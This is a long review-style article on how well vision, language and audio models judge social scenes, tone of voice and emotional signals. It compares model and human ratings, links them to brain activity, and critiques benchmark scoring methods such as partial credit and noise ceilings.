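The video model had its clearest advantage in the motion and body areas. A video model processes several frames together, so its features can represent movement, which is mostly lost when features from separate frames are averaged. But only video models were trained on Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions, so the advantage could come partly from having learned about actions. On average, video models also beat image models in the posterior STS, although BEiT v2 did slightly better there than X3D-S.

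In the superior temporal sulcus (STS), the hand-engineered features predicted brain activity about as well as the best networks. Language models were not the best predictor in any region, even though captions had predicted people's ratings well. Garcia and colleagues take this as evidence that people do not make these judgements only from concepts they could put into words. A model can therefore predict people's answers without resembling the brain activity behind them.

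Results from longer films are more favourable to vision models. *High-level visual information underlies social and language processing in the STS* reports that the last two layers of a vision model best explained activity in both the social and the language regions of the superior temporal sulcus (STS) while people watched a whole film. Features from language models explained activity in the language regions equally well.

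### Distance, depth and direction

Part of what vision models lack may be fairly simple information about where people are and which way they face. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) used software to estimate each person's position and facing direction in three dimensions from the same clips, giving six numbers per person, or twelve per clip. These numbers predicted the ratings almost as well as the full positions of 45 points on each body, with an average difference in correlation of .03. Removing depth made the average correlation .29 lower than with the full body positions.

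The full body positions were better than 99% of more than 350 vision models at predicting whether people faced each other, and better than 76% at predicting whether they were communicating. When Qin and Isik added the twelve numbers to the vision models' own features, the average correlation rose by .29 for facing and by .15 for communicating. The software had averaged each person's position over the whole clip, so these gains did not depend on movement. Explicit layout also worked well in *Relational gaze information predicts human behavior and neural responses*, where a small network that connects people according to where they are looking matched much larger vision and language models on three-second clips.

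Qin and Isik conclude that people rely on three-dimensional position and direction. Their results show that this information predicts people's ratings and is not easy to extract from many models. But it could predict the ratings without people using it, if it varies along with the cues they do use. Moving or turning the people in a scene while keeping everything else the same would test the conclusion more directly.

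### Asking a chat model for its ratings

Santavirta and colleagues took a more direct approach and asked a model for ratings. They chose 234 clips, mostly from Hollywood films and averaging about ten seconds, and took two still images from each. Using a slider, 2,254 people rated how strongly features such as crying, flirting or dominance were present, with ten ratings for each item and feature. The analysis kept 136 of the 138 features.

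Despite the title, the main results come from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI has since released much stronger models. GPT-4.1 could not take in video directly, so the researchers gave it eight frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech. This means only the still images test how well it judges from pictures alone. The researchers collected every rating five times and averaged the results.

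Across all features and items, the model's ratings correlated .79 with the human averages, both for images and for clips. That figure partly reflects how common each feature is. A model would get a positive correlation just by always rating talking higher than crying, because talking is more common in films. Calculating the correlation separately for each feature removes this effect.

| Average correlation per feature | Still images | Film clips |
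|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the average of ten people | .74 | .74 |
| One person with the average of the others | .59 | .66 |
| Five people with five others | .75 | .81 |

GPT-4.1 beat the typical single rater on 95% of features for images and 85% for clips. The comparison with groups of five slightly favors the model, because its ratings were compared with the steadier average of ten people. The noise ceiling formulas allow a rough correction. If the ratings of two groups of five correlate at .75, those of two single raters correlate at about .38, and the average of ten has a reliability of about .86. Five people would then correlate about .80 with a panel of ten, and a perfect predictor about .93. For clips, these figures are .85 and .95. On this estimate, GPT-4.1 did about as well as the average of three raters for images and two for clips, well short of the ceiling.

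The model's weaknesses are consistent with the information it lacked. On the clips, it did considerably worse than a single person at rating yelling, whispering and talking, which viewers can hear but a transcript only partly conveys. Its correlations ranged from .27 for ignoring someone, which requires noticing that an expected response does not come, to .93 for crying. The model also gave lower ratings than people did when a feature was only slightly present, so it may miss subtle signs. It refused to rate 17 images and six clips, most of which showed sex.

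*GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and Nummenmaa, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used older GPT-4 models. For clips, the average correlation per feature was .53, below the .62 of a single rater, and the model beat a single rater on only 22% of features. The rise to .74 within about a year is large, but the better model may not explain all of it, because the earlier version used two or four frames per clip instead of eight.

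Santavirta and colleagues also used the ratings to analyse the brain activity of 97 people watching similar clips. For each feature, they mapped where activity rose and fell with the human ratings and, separately, with GPT-4.1's. The two maps correlated .92 on average, but about a quarter of the locations that were statistically significant with the model's ratings were not significant with human ratings. Unlike the Johns Hopkins test, which used a network's internal features, this one used GPT-4.1's answers. The results show that these answers can stand in for human labels, at about $100 instead of more than $10,000, though the researchers point out that this does not show the model processes scenes as the brain does.

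### Why both results can hold

The two studies measured different things. Garcia and colleagues tried to predict ratings from fixed features, using a weighted sum fitted to 200 examples. GPT-4.1 could draw on what it had learned from text about what people in such scenes tend to feel and want. The Johns Hopkins study had no model that combined pictures with a chat model's knowledge. Its vision models didn't use language, and people described the scenes for its language models. A chat model that accepts images may be able to both describe a frame and interpret it using what it learned from text.

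The Finnish study also used film scenes, in which directors choose shots and actors' expressions to make the scene clear within seconds, while the Johns Hopkins clips showed everyday actions. Many of the Finnish study's 136 features, such as sitting or eating, are also plainly visible.

The studies also judged success by different standards. Garcia and colleagues compared models with the noise ceiling, while Santavirta and colleagues mainly compared theirs with one person or five. GPT-4.1 would also fall short of the noise ceiling. In Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions*, Leyla Isik, the senior researcher at Johns Hopkins, discussed recognising what people are doing and said "these systems can't right now". This fairly describes most of the vision models her team tested, but it is too broad for AI in general. Asking a chat model to rate the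 Johns Hopkins clips would compare the two findings more directly, but neither study did so.

### Newer models and longer films

*Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported less impressive results than the Finnish study. While watching three short cartoons or excerpts, one group of people moved a joystick to show how pleasant the film was at each moment, and a separate group used it to show how strongly they sensed the characters' thoughts and feelings. Three open models, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaDA-V, rated single frames taken about once a second.

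The models' ratings had an average correlation with people's ratings of .43 for pleasantness and .27 for mental states, after the researchers shifted the ratings in time to allow for people's slower responses. Results varied widely between films. Before that shift, Qwen3-VL's correlation for pleasantness was .64 in *Despicable Me* but only .06 in *Partly Cloudy*. The models agreed more with one another than with people, which suggests that they share errors. If so, averaging several models would help less than averaging several people.

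These figures do not show that models have become worse, because the three models are small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and saw each frame without the story that led up to it. When Huang and colleagues added descriptions of earlier frames, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 often came closer to people, especially with 8 to 12 seconds of context. But the descriptions also misled Gemma 3 near the start of one film, where it attributed strong mental states to a character when people saw little sign of any.

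*Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, compared ways of predicting brain activity in 66 viewers aged 5 to 22. Simple visual features from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, gave stronger and more widespread predictions than scene descriptions written by LLaDA-V. As in the Johns Hopkins work, words were a poor substitute for images in predicting brain activity. Huang and colleagues recommend using model ratings to complement human ratings, not replace them.

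### Training on people's responses

If ordinary training leaves social information out or makes it hard to extract, human responses might supply the missing lesson. Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025), in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, tried this with brain recordings of six people watching the sitcom *Friends*. They started with TVLT, a model with about 90 million parameters that takes in video and sound but no text. For each moment of a recording, the model received the preceding 12 seconds of the programme. If *o* is the average of its output vectors and *y* the activity measured in the STS, training reduced the error

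‖*W o* − *y*‖²

by adjusting both the conversion weights *W* and the model itself. The team trained a separate model for each viewer on the first three seasons and tested it on the fourth.

The trained models predicted activity better in the STS and in a neighbouring area that had not been a target. They also became better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips, even after Policzer and colleagues removed every clip from *Friends*. The brain-tuned models beat a control model trained on the same episodes without the brain recordings, so the recordings contributed something that the episodes alone did not. But the models did not improve at recognising emotion or sentiment in YouTube videos of people talking to the camera. They may have learned something specific to sitcoms, such as how studio laughter follows a sarcastic line. Because TVLT also processes the programme's sound, the experiment cannot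 show how much of the improvement came from the picture.

People's choices are much cheaper to collect than brain scans. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, showed 245 participants three of the Johns Hopkins clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They used the 49,484 choices to work out how similar each pair of clips seemed to people. They then trained video models to place clips close together if people found them similar, changing fewer than 2% of each model's parameters.

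| Model | Variation in human similarity explained on new clips |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, before training | 5.8% |
| Best untrained video model (X3D-M) | 12.4% |
| Best language model, from captions | 13.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, trained on people's choices | 16.5% |
| V-JEPA 2, trained on people's choices | 17.2% |
| Noise ceiling | 21.3% |

The gap between the captions and the best untrained video model is too small here to read much into. The gain from training is clearer. V-JEPA 2.1 reached only 12.3% when trained to imitate the language model's similarities instead of people's, which suggests that people's choices contained visual information missing from the captions.

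The training also helped with scenes without people. Garcia and Isik tested V-JEPA 2.1 on animations in which two geometric shapes interact, using a simple classifier trained on 400 of them. Accuracy on new animations rose from 55% to 81%, close to the average human agreement of about 83%. On the original clips, the trained model's features were better than before at predicting valence, arousal and dominance, but slightly worse at predicting whether two people were communicating.

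## Hearing the tone of voice apart from the words

A silent clip shows what a model can judge from the picture alone, but tone of voice is harder to isolate because recorded speech also contains words. A model given only the audio can name the right emotion from the words, as it could from a written transcript, without using the tone.

### How much the words give away

In some collections of emotional speech, the words alone usually reveal the emotion. The actors in eNTERFACE'05 read sentences written to express a particular emotion, such as "You're getting paid to work, not drink coffee!" for anger. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-audio only the transcripts of these clips, and it picked the right emotion out of six 82% of the time. When it also had the sound, it scored 87%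 or 91% on a held-out part of the collection, depending on the prompt.

MELD, a collection of lines from the sitcom *Friends*, is a less revealing test of whether a model hears tone of voice. GPT-audio was about 60% accurate when given only the transcripts. Adding the sound lowered its accuracy to 58% with a short prompt and 54% with a more detailed one.

Models can sometimes answer a question about a recording from its wording alone. On *GlobeAudio* (2026), a multilingual test of questions about recordings, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash answered about 72% of the questions correctly with the sound, 63% with a transcript instead and 47% with neither. Tone may explain some of the nine-point gap between sound and transcript, but a transcript also leaves out background noises and differences between speakers. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) divides the score without audio by the score with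 it, which would give about 0.65 (47/72) here.

### What a listener and a reader would answer

The first item below is the eNTERFACE'05 sentence. The next two are real answers that patients gave to an automated clinical caller, which people labelled after listening in *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026). The last is from *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which used speech synthesis to put words and tone in conflict. For the first and last items, which are acted and synthetic, the listener's answer is the emotion the voice is meant to convey.

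| Words | Listener | Transcript reader |
|---|---|---|
| "You're getting paid to work, not drink coffee!" | angry | angry |
| "Some of the time" (first patient) | frustrated | not frustrated |
| "Some of the time" (second patient) | not frustrated | not frustrated |
| "I am fine" | sad | happy or neutral |

On sentences like the one about coffee, the reader can match the listener every time. On pairs like the two patients' answers, the reader has to give the same answer twice, so it gets exactly one right. Using the same sentence in different voices is an especially clear test because the reader can't score above 50% from the words alone. On sentences like "I am fine" in a sad voice, the reader is wrong whenever it takes the words literally. But a program could do well on a test containing only contradictions by answering the opposite of what the words suggest, so a good test also includes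 clips in which voice and words agree.

### Neutral, matching and contradictory words

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a test called LISTEN with 7,939 questions. In some clips, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. In others, the words match the emotion or, in sarcastic lines from television, contradict it. The rest contain only wordless sounds such as laughter and sighs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the six models.

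| Words in the clip | Always choosing the commonest emotion | Qwen3-Omni, sound | Qwen3-Omni, sound and transcript | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sound | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sound and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16.9 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| Matching | 26.5 | 42.4 | 43.1 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Contradictory | 39.0 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 36.9 | 42.6 |
| None | 32.6 | 21.0 | not tested | 15.7 | not tested |

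To allow for response bias, the researchers also calculated the score a model would get by giving its usual mix of answers at random. If *p*_k is the share of its answers that name emotion *k*, and *q*_k is the share of clips that express it, the expected score is

Σ_k *p*_k *q*_k.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on neutral sentences, this is 12.8%, so the sound added about 22 percentage points. It added about 14 points on contradictory clips and only six on wordless ones. The models therefore got some information from the voice, but not much. On sarcastic lines they mostly answered "ridicule" or "frustration" whatever the speaker's particular emotion was, which suggests that they detected the sarcasm but not the emotion behind it.

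Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.9% on neutral sentences, lower than people who heard only the voice in CREMA-D (41%) and RAVDESS (60%). Those two collections supplied some of the sentences, but the mix of clips and the answer choices differed.

Models sometimes relied less on the voice when they also received a written transcript. On neutral sentences, Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell from 34.0% with sound alone to 19.8% with the transcript added, even though the transcript only repeated the words in the recording. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved. In *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of Persian tests, adding the written text made almost no difference on tasks about the voice, but it made models worse at recognising the style of a recited poem.

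Chen, Ho and colleagues asked models to identify the emotion in the voice in each clip and whether the words were positive, neutral or negative. They took sentences from Reddit and used a speech synthesiser to voice them in the tones of actors from CREMA-D. Three listeners, two of them co-authors, judged the tone of 150 clips, and their majority answer matched the intended tone 64.6% of the time. The best model before further training, Audio Flamingo 3, was right about the tone in 42.6% of the full test set and about the words in 78.0%. When positive words such as "I am fine" were spoken in a sad voice, none of the four models got both answers right more than 2% of the time. Audio Flamingo 3 got both right 44% of the time when positive words were spoken in an angry voice.

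*Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used synthetic speech. In one of its 378 clips, the speaker says "Happy birthday to you, this is a gift for you" in a perfunctory tone to someone they dislike. Twelve people checked the clips and discarded any in which the words obscured the tone, so people can hear the intended emotion in the rest. Existing emotion-recognition systems did much worse on these clips than on ordinary speech.

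### Newer systems and real calls

Most of the models in these experiments are a year or more old, and some newer ones clearly use prosody. In *SEABED* (2026), a test of South-East Asian speech, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 54.5% of questions about sentences with ambiguous prosody when given the audio, but only 14.9% when given an accurate transcript.

Real conversations are harder, partly because people say so little. Michael and colleagues found that about 59% of patients' turns in more than 2,000 clinical calls were one or two words long, compared with 13% of turns in IEMOCAP, a standard collection of acted dialogue. They tested five models on 714 turns from 30 calls, including 39 turns in which a frustrated patient said a single word. Each model detected the frustration in only three or four of those 39 turns when working from the transcripts.

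Sound helped some models and not others. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 frustrated turns when prompted to attend to delivery, but only four with the neutral instruction also used for transcripts. With the delivery prompt, it also raised 77 false alarms among the 278 single-word turns where the speaker was not frustrated, so fewer than one in four of its alarms was correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a later model in the same family, caught only four even when prompted to attend to delivery.

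Short turns do seem to contain usable evidence. Three annotators were unanimous on 75% of single-word turns in the six calls they all labelled, almost as often as on turns of 11 words or more (79%). They could listen to the surrounding conversation, which the models could not. But even when given the question the patient was answering, models working from transcripts identified only three to five of the 21 frustrated single-word turns in those calls.

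Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested whether voice agents change what they do when the same words arrive in a different voice or with a different background sound. Each system also received the transcript, and a cascade, which works only from transcribed speech, served as the comparison. If *S* is the system's score and *C* the cascade's, the gain from sound is

(*S*_sound − *S*_transcript) − (*C*_sound − *C*_transcript).

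The second bracket removes changes caused by transcription alone, such as misheard numbers. Of the 23 systems that could be given this test in September 2026, 11 had a reliably positive gain.

The four leading systems identified the cues about as often as some 20 volunteers did (0.77 against 0.79, after a correction for guessing), but they were worse at acting on them. On calls where the sound meant that the caller needed protection, those four carried out the routine request 34% of the time, compared with 41% for all 28 systems together and 58% for the cascade. The volunteers did so on 18% of the calls they answered. The comparison with people is rough, because the volunteers knew from the game that the voice mattered but did not see the agent's written rules.

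When the four leading systems recognised panic, gasping or similar alarm in a caller's voice, they followed the words rather than the tone only 6% of the time, compared with 52% for quieter states such as confusion or resignation. In one elder-care call, the caller says "I'm alright, dear" in slurred speech. All four systems recognised the slurring but made a routine check-in instead of arranging a welfare check.

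On emotional calls, the same systems gained 0.33 from sound when the instructions specified what to do about the caller's state, and nothing when they did not. This suggests that models sometimes fail to respond to a tone because they don't treat it as relevant, even though they can detect it. *Hear2Act* (2026) supports this. According to Mangla, appropriate action in that study rose from 15.3% to 39.6% when the state a model had inferred from the audio was written into its text input. A weakness of Mangla's test is that most of the scored clips were approved only by an automatic judge, which agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips where a comparison was possible.

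### Mismatches in ordinary speech

Sarcasm and synthetic contradictions are extreme cases of a mismatch between voice and words. Jing and Laban measured how large the mismatch was in existing recordings. They used eNTERFACE'05, 2,074 lines from MELD, and 4,211 clips from CMU-MOSEI, a collection of online videos in which people give unscripted opinions.

They described the emotion in each channel with three numbers, for how pleasant, how aroused and how dominant it was. For the words, they averaged published ratings of each word. For the sound, they used a network trained to estimate the same qualities from speech. The distance between these two sets of numbers, *d*, measures the mismatch. They then fitted two overlapping bell curves to the distances in a collection, one centred on small mismatches and one on large ones. The incongruence score is the probability that a clip belongs to the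 curve with the larger distances:

*p* = π₂*N*₂(*d*) / (π₁*N*₁(*d*) + π₂*N*₂(*d*)),

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the curves and π₁ and π₂ their shares of the clips. Two raters checked 180 clips from eNTERFACE'05. They called 15% to 17% of the low-scoring clips mismatched, compared with 85% to 92% of the others. The raters agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.46), so mismatch is itself partly a matter of opinion.

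The researchers next asked whether a higher score made errors more likely. The table shows odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 means more errors on mismatched clips. A ratio of 1.25 means the odds of an error rise by a quarter with each standard deviation increase in the score. One such increase would raise a model's error rate from its usual 11% to about 13%.

| Collection | GPT-5.2, transcript | GPT-audio-1.5, transcript | GPT-audio-1.5, sound and transcript |
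|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| MELD | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.20 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-audio-1.5 scored about equally well from the eNTERFACE'05 transcripts alone, with 83.2% and 81.8% correct. GPT-audio-1.5 made reliably fewer errors on mismatched clips, while GPT-5.2 showed no reliable effect. Neither model received the sound, so neither could have detected a clash between voice and words. The score must partly reflect a difference in how the two models handle the wording of those clips.

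The choice of model matters for any transcript-only control. If researchers gave the transcripts to GPT-5.2 and the sound to GPT-audio-1.5, adding sound would seem to raise the ratio only from 1.12 to 1.25. When GPT-audio-1.5 is used for both, the ratio rises from 0.78 to 1.25. The two models' results on transcripts did not differ in this way for MELD or CMU-MOSEI, so the problem doesn't arise with every dataset.

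Jing and Laban conclude that mismatch causes errors when a model has to combine voice and words. The evidence for this is suggestive but fragile. Although the ratio with sound was above 1 in all three collections, adding sound did not reliably change it in MELD or CMU-MOSEI. In eNTERFACE'05, the ratio with sound fell to 1.01 in an analysis with fewer statistical controls. Counting refusals to answer as errors also removed most of the effect in CMU-MOSEI. Two other model families showed no reliable effect on samples from MELD and CMU-MOSEI, though these samples were smaller.

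### When written text overrides the recording

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when text and sound disagree. It uses conflicts between written and spoken words, not between words and tone. For example, a model might be given a text saying that closed stations appear in normal font and a recording saying that open stations do, and then have to choose between "open" and "closed". A model that followed each source equally often would choose the recording's answer 50% of the time.

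Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came after the recording, but about half the time when the text came first. Ultravox favoured the text in either order. To find out why, the researchers identified the parts of each network that contributed most to carrying information from the text to the answer, which they call the text circuit. They then replaced that circuit's activity at the written words with average values, which removed most of the information it carried about the particular sentence. The table shows how often the models then chose the answer that matched the recording.

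| Type of conflict | Qwen2-Audio, normal | Qwen2-Audio, text circuit removed | Ultravox, normal | Ultravox, text circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 33% | 82% | 37% | 92% |
| Negation | 40% | 67% | 22% | 81% |
| Number | 44% | 85% | 18% | 95% |
| Time | 37% | 79% | 36% | 93% |

The recording's content was therefore still present in the network even when the text determined the answer. Cho and colleagues also conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses that content. The experiment supports this less firmly, because a model that gave text more weight without suppressing the recording would also switch to the recording once the text's content was gone.

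Removing the circuit would damage a model's ability to use language, so the researchers tried a gentler repair called back-patching. They run the model once and save the vectors at the recording's positions in a late layer. They then run it again and put those vectors in place of the ones at the same positions in an earlier layer:

*h*_early ← *h*_late.

The later layers therefore start from a more fully processed version of the recording. Across eight languages, this raised the share of answers that followed the recording from about 35% to 46% on average. With synthetic voices, Qwen2-Audio gained 16 percentage points and Ultravox gained seven. With natural voices, they gained 13 and two. Qwen3-Omni, tested only in English, also gained 16 points and reached 64%. Cho and colleagues also tested Qwen2-Audio on cases where text and recording agreed, and its answers hardly changed.

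These gains depend partly on choosing suitable layers for each language and type of conflict. When the researchers used the same pair of layers for every case in Qwen2-Audio, the average gain fell to six points, and the model followed English recordings slightly less often than before. The test treats neither source as correct, so the gains show a change in which source the model follows, not better accuracy.

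Back-patching may work less well for tone, because it copies back vectors from late layers, where tone can be harder to recover. Speech encoders do register prosody, and those in *Prosodic ABX* (2026) had most trouble with the same English stress contrasts as people did (a correlation of .94). But Chen, Ho and colleagues found that probes could identify tone with about 75% accuracy at the encoder, compared with 67% at the last layer of Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 and 59% at the last layer of Qwen2-Audio.

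Further training addressed this loss more directly. After Chen, Ho and colleagues trained the models on their synthetic clips, tone became up to 17 points easier to recover in Qwen2-Audio's late layers. The three open models then named the intended tone 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the listeners. The gains were much smaller on recordings from other collections, where Qwen2-Audio improved by 5.5 points and Audio Flamingo 3 by 1.3, while Kimi-Audio got 3.5 points worse. The models may therefore have partly learned traces of the synthesiser that people don't notice.

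## Recognising emotions and social signals in a clip

Most tests of emotion recognition use clips that combine a face, a tone of voice and words, as ordinary conversation does. They count an answer as correct if it matches the one a few human raters gave, so the noise ceiling (the best score that can be expected given inconsistent ratings) depends on how well those raters agreed.

### What emotion datasets ask for

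Researchers have relied on a small number of shared collections, which Ravi, Bargum and colleagues (2026), in *Social Signal Bench*, compare.

| Collection | Material | What raters judged | Source of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 10,039 turns of dialogue by ten actors | emotion category, plus dimensions such as arousal | several raters |
| MELD | 13,708 lines of television dialogue | emotion and sentiment | majority of three raters |
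| M3ED | 24,449 lines from 56 television series | seven emotions, including blends | majority of three raters |
| CMU-MOSEI | 23,453 sentences by 1,000 speakers | sentiment and the intensity of six emotions | average of three crowdworkers |
| DAiSEE | 9,068 video snippets of 112 users | boredom, confusion, engagement, frustration | crowdworkers, with psychologists checking a subset |

For MELD and M3ED, the published measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa. If *P*_o is how often two raters agree and *P*_e is how often they would agree by chance, then

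κ = (*P*_o − *P*_e) / (1 − *P*_e).

Kappa is 0.43 for MELD and 0.59 for M3ED. If two raters would agree on 30% of lines by chance, MELD's kappa means that two raters agreed on about 60% of them. Three raters can't all agree more often than two do, so all three agreed on at most 60% of the lines. On the other 40% or more, at least one rater gave an answer that would count as wrong in a test based on the majority answer.

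A majority vote also treats a line that split the raters the same as one they all agreed on. When raters must choose a single emotion, they have to label a speaker who seems both tired and irritated as one or the other.

### A broad benchmark and its human baseline

*EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) groups emotion tasks into three kinds: basic recognition, understanding emotion in conversations, and analysis of socially complex cases. According to the review *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025), the benchmark draws on more than 5,000 clips from 11 existing collections. People scored about 73 out of 100, and the best of 19 models scored about 62. Much stronger models have appeared since.

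The review points out that a model answers only once per clip, even when the clip contains several turns of conversation. The benchmark therefore cannot test whether a model would revise its reading after seeing how the other person reacted. The benchmark scores written explanations with measures similar to BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text, so a correct explanation in different words can score badly.

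### Ten signals that can occur together

Social Signal Bench (Ravi and colleagues, November 2026) tests how well a system recognises social signals, which are states that observers infer from behaviour. For each clip, the system can name several, one or none of ten signals: agreement, confidence, interest, frustration, uncertainty, hesitation, stress, confusion, scepticism and disagreement. It also classifies the speaker as engaged, neutral or disengaged. The researchers chose signals that would be useful for giving people feedback on conversations, at first in sales training.

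The video test has 2,372 clips, each 5 to 20 seconds long, from 75 online videos, six sales calls and four long video conversations. All are in English and show one speaker clearly. The raters marked no signal in 47% of the clips. The researchers kept these clips because leaving them out inflates a model's score. In an internal check, one model scored 0.62 on a balanced set but 0.44 when signals were as common as in real recordings.

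The raters were behavioural and social science graduates on an internship programme, who first practised on calibration videos. At least three of them watched each recording independently. They marked when each signal began and ended, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They were told that marking a signal that wasn't there was worse than missing one that was. An expert then reviewed only the marks that no other rater had matched with the same or a related signal.

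Even so, agreement was low for some signals, with a kappa of 0.19 for interest, 0.23 for scepticism, 0.25 for stress and 0.33 for uncertainty. These figures are not directly comparable with MELD's 0.43 because they measure agreement second by second, so they also fall when two raters notice the same signal but disagree about when it started. Ravi and colleagues report that, for video, more of the remaining disagreement was about timing than about whether a signal was present.

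### How the score works

Instead of taking a vote, Ravi and colleagues give each signal a weight that reflects the evidence for it. Low, medium and high confidence count as 0.33, 0.66 and 1. If *n* raters mark a signal at some moment, with average confidence *a*, its weight at that moment is

*s* = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*,

and its weight for the clip is the average over the moments when someone marked it. One rater with medium confidence gives a weight of 0.66, and three with low confidence give 0.70.

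The formula leaves out raters who did not mark a signal, so a single rater with high confidence gives it the full weight of 1 even if no one else marked it. If a second rater then marks the same signal with low confidence, the average confidence falls to 0.665 and the weight drops to 0.89, although the signal now has more support.

The score then gives partial credit for near misses. Naming the right signal earns a credit of 1. Naming one from the same group, such as confusion for uncertainty, earns 0.66. A signal from a neighbouring group, such as stress for uncertainty, earns 0.33, and an unrelated one earns nothing. The scoring program pairs each answer with at most one of the raters' signals and calculates

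score = 2*S* / (*N* + *W*).

Here *S* is the sum of weight times credit over all pairs, and *W* is the total weight of all the signals the raters marked. *N* is a sum over all answers, where each paired answer counts as its partner's weight and each unpaired answer counts as 1. The program chooses the pairing that gives the highest score over the whole test. Researchers usually report this score as a percentage.

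In the paper's example clip, the raters found uncertainty (weight 0.9) and hesitation (0.6), so *W* is 1.5. A model that names only hesitation has *S* = 0.6 and *N* = 0.6, and scores 1.2 / 2.1 = 0.571. A model that names confusion and hesitation gets 0.66 × 0.9 = 0.594 for confusion and 0.6 for hesitation. Its *S* is 1.194 and its *N* is 1.5, so it scores 2.388 / 3 = 0.796. The last column below gives the usual F1 score, which balances missed signals against false alarms and allows no partial credit.

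| Model's answer | *S* | *N* | Score with partial credit | Ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncertainty, hesitation | 1.500 | 1.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| confusion, hesitation | 1.194 | 1.5 | 0.796 | 0.500 |
| hesitation | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0.571 | 0.667 |
| boredom, hesitation | 0.600 | 1.6 | 0.387 | 0.500 |

Ordinary F1 gives confusion no more credit than boredom, which isn't one of the ten signals, and a model scores higher by leaving out a signal than by naming a closely related one. The same thing happened when the researchers took the correct answers for the whole test and either deleted half of the labels that had both related and unrelated alternatives or replaced them with others from the same group. Ordinary F1 was 0.825 after deletion and 0.743 after replacement. With partial credit, the scores were 0.826 after deletion and 0.903 after replacement.

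Ravi and colleagues set the credits by hand and have not yet tested whether people regard mistaking uncertainty for confusion as a mild error. The choice of credits makes little difference to the ranking of models. When they tried nine combinations, only four models with almost identical scores changed places.

Partial credit does, however, raise the score for some uninformed answers. Adding a signal to an answer raises the score if it can be matched with an unpaired signal the raters marked, at a credit above half the current score. At a score of 0.41 the threshold is about 0.2, so even a signal from a neighbouring group raises the score. "Confidence" gets a credit of at least 0.33 whenever the raters marked confidence, agreement or interest, and "hesitation" gets at least 0.33 whenever they marked any of the other seven signals. A program that gave both answers for every clip would get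 some credit on every clip with a signal, but would lose points on clips without one.

### What the models scored

Each model received about 1,400 words of definitions and typical cues for the signals. Some models could not take in video with its sound, so the researchers gave them a transcript of the speech.

| Model | Speech supplied as | Score on video |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | transcript | 40.9 |
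| Gemini 3.8 Flash | sound | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | sound | 40.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | sound | 40.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | transcript | 39.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | transcript | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | sound | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, after post-training | sound | 44.0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the best general model, worked without sound from one frame per second and the text of what was said, yet it finished only 1.3 points behind a model that had sound. That gap is surprisingly small for signals that people supposedly infer from pauses and changes of tone. It fits the earlier evidence that models with access to sound often rely on the words, but the comparison is loose because the models differ in much more than their input.

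Post-training, or further training of a finished model on examples of a particular task, made a larger difference than the choice among the leading general models. Training on the benchmark's own examples raised the score of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model from 2025, by 23.5 points. After this training, it beat Muse Spark by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.9). On a separate measure of how well models judge engagement, it scored 58.4, against 43.0 for the best general model.

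During this training, the picture and sound encoders stayed fixed, and only parts of the language model changed. The vectors that reached the language model must therefore already have contained useful evidence that it did not turn into correct answers before training. Some of the gain probably came from learning the raters' habits, such as which signals they marked most often and when they marked none. About a fifth of the training clips had no signal, to teach the model when to give an empty answer. The post-trained model's lead also came partly from the more common signals. When the researchers counted all ten signals equally and removed partial credit, it fell to third place, with 31.0 against 33.1 for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and 32.8 for Gemini 4 Argon.

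The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Seven of the eight work at Interhuman AI, a company that trains its own models to recognise social signals. They chose the signals, designed the score, wrote the instructions for competing models and trained the model that came first. As precautions, they fixed the choice of test recordings before training and ran the selected model on the test only once. They argue that their detailed instructions helped the general models, which would probably do worse with a short prompt.

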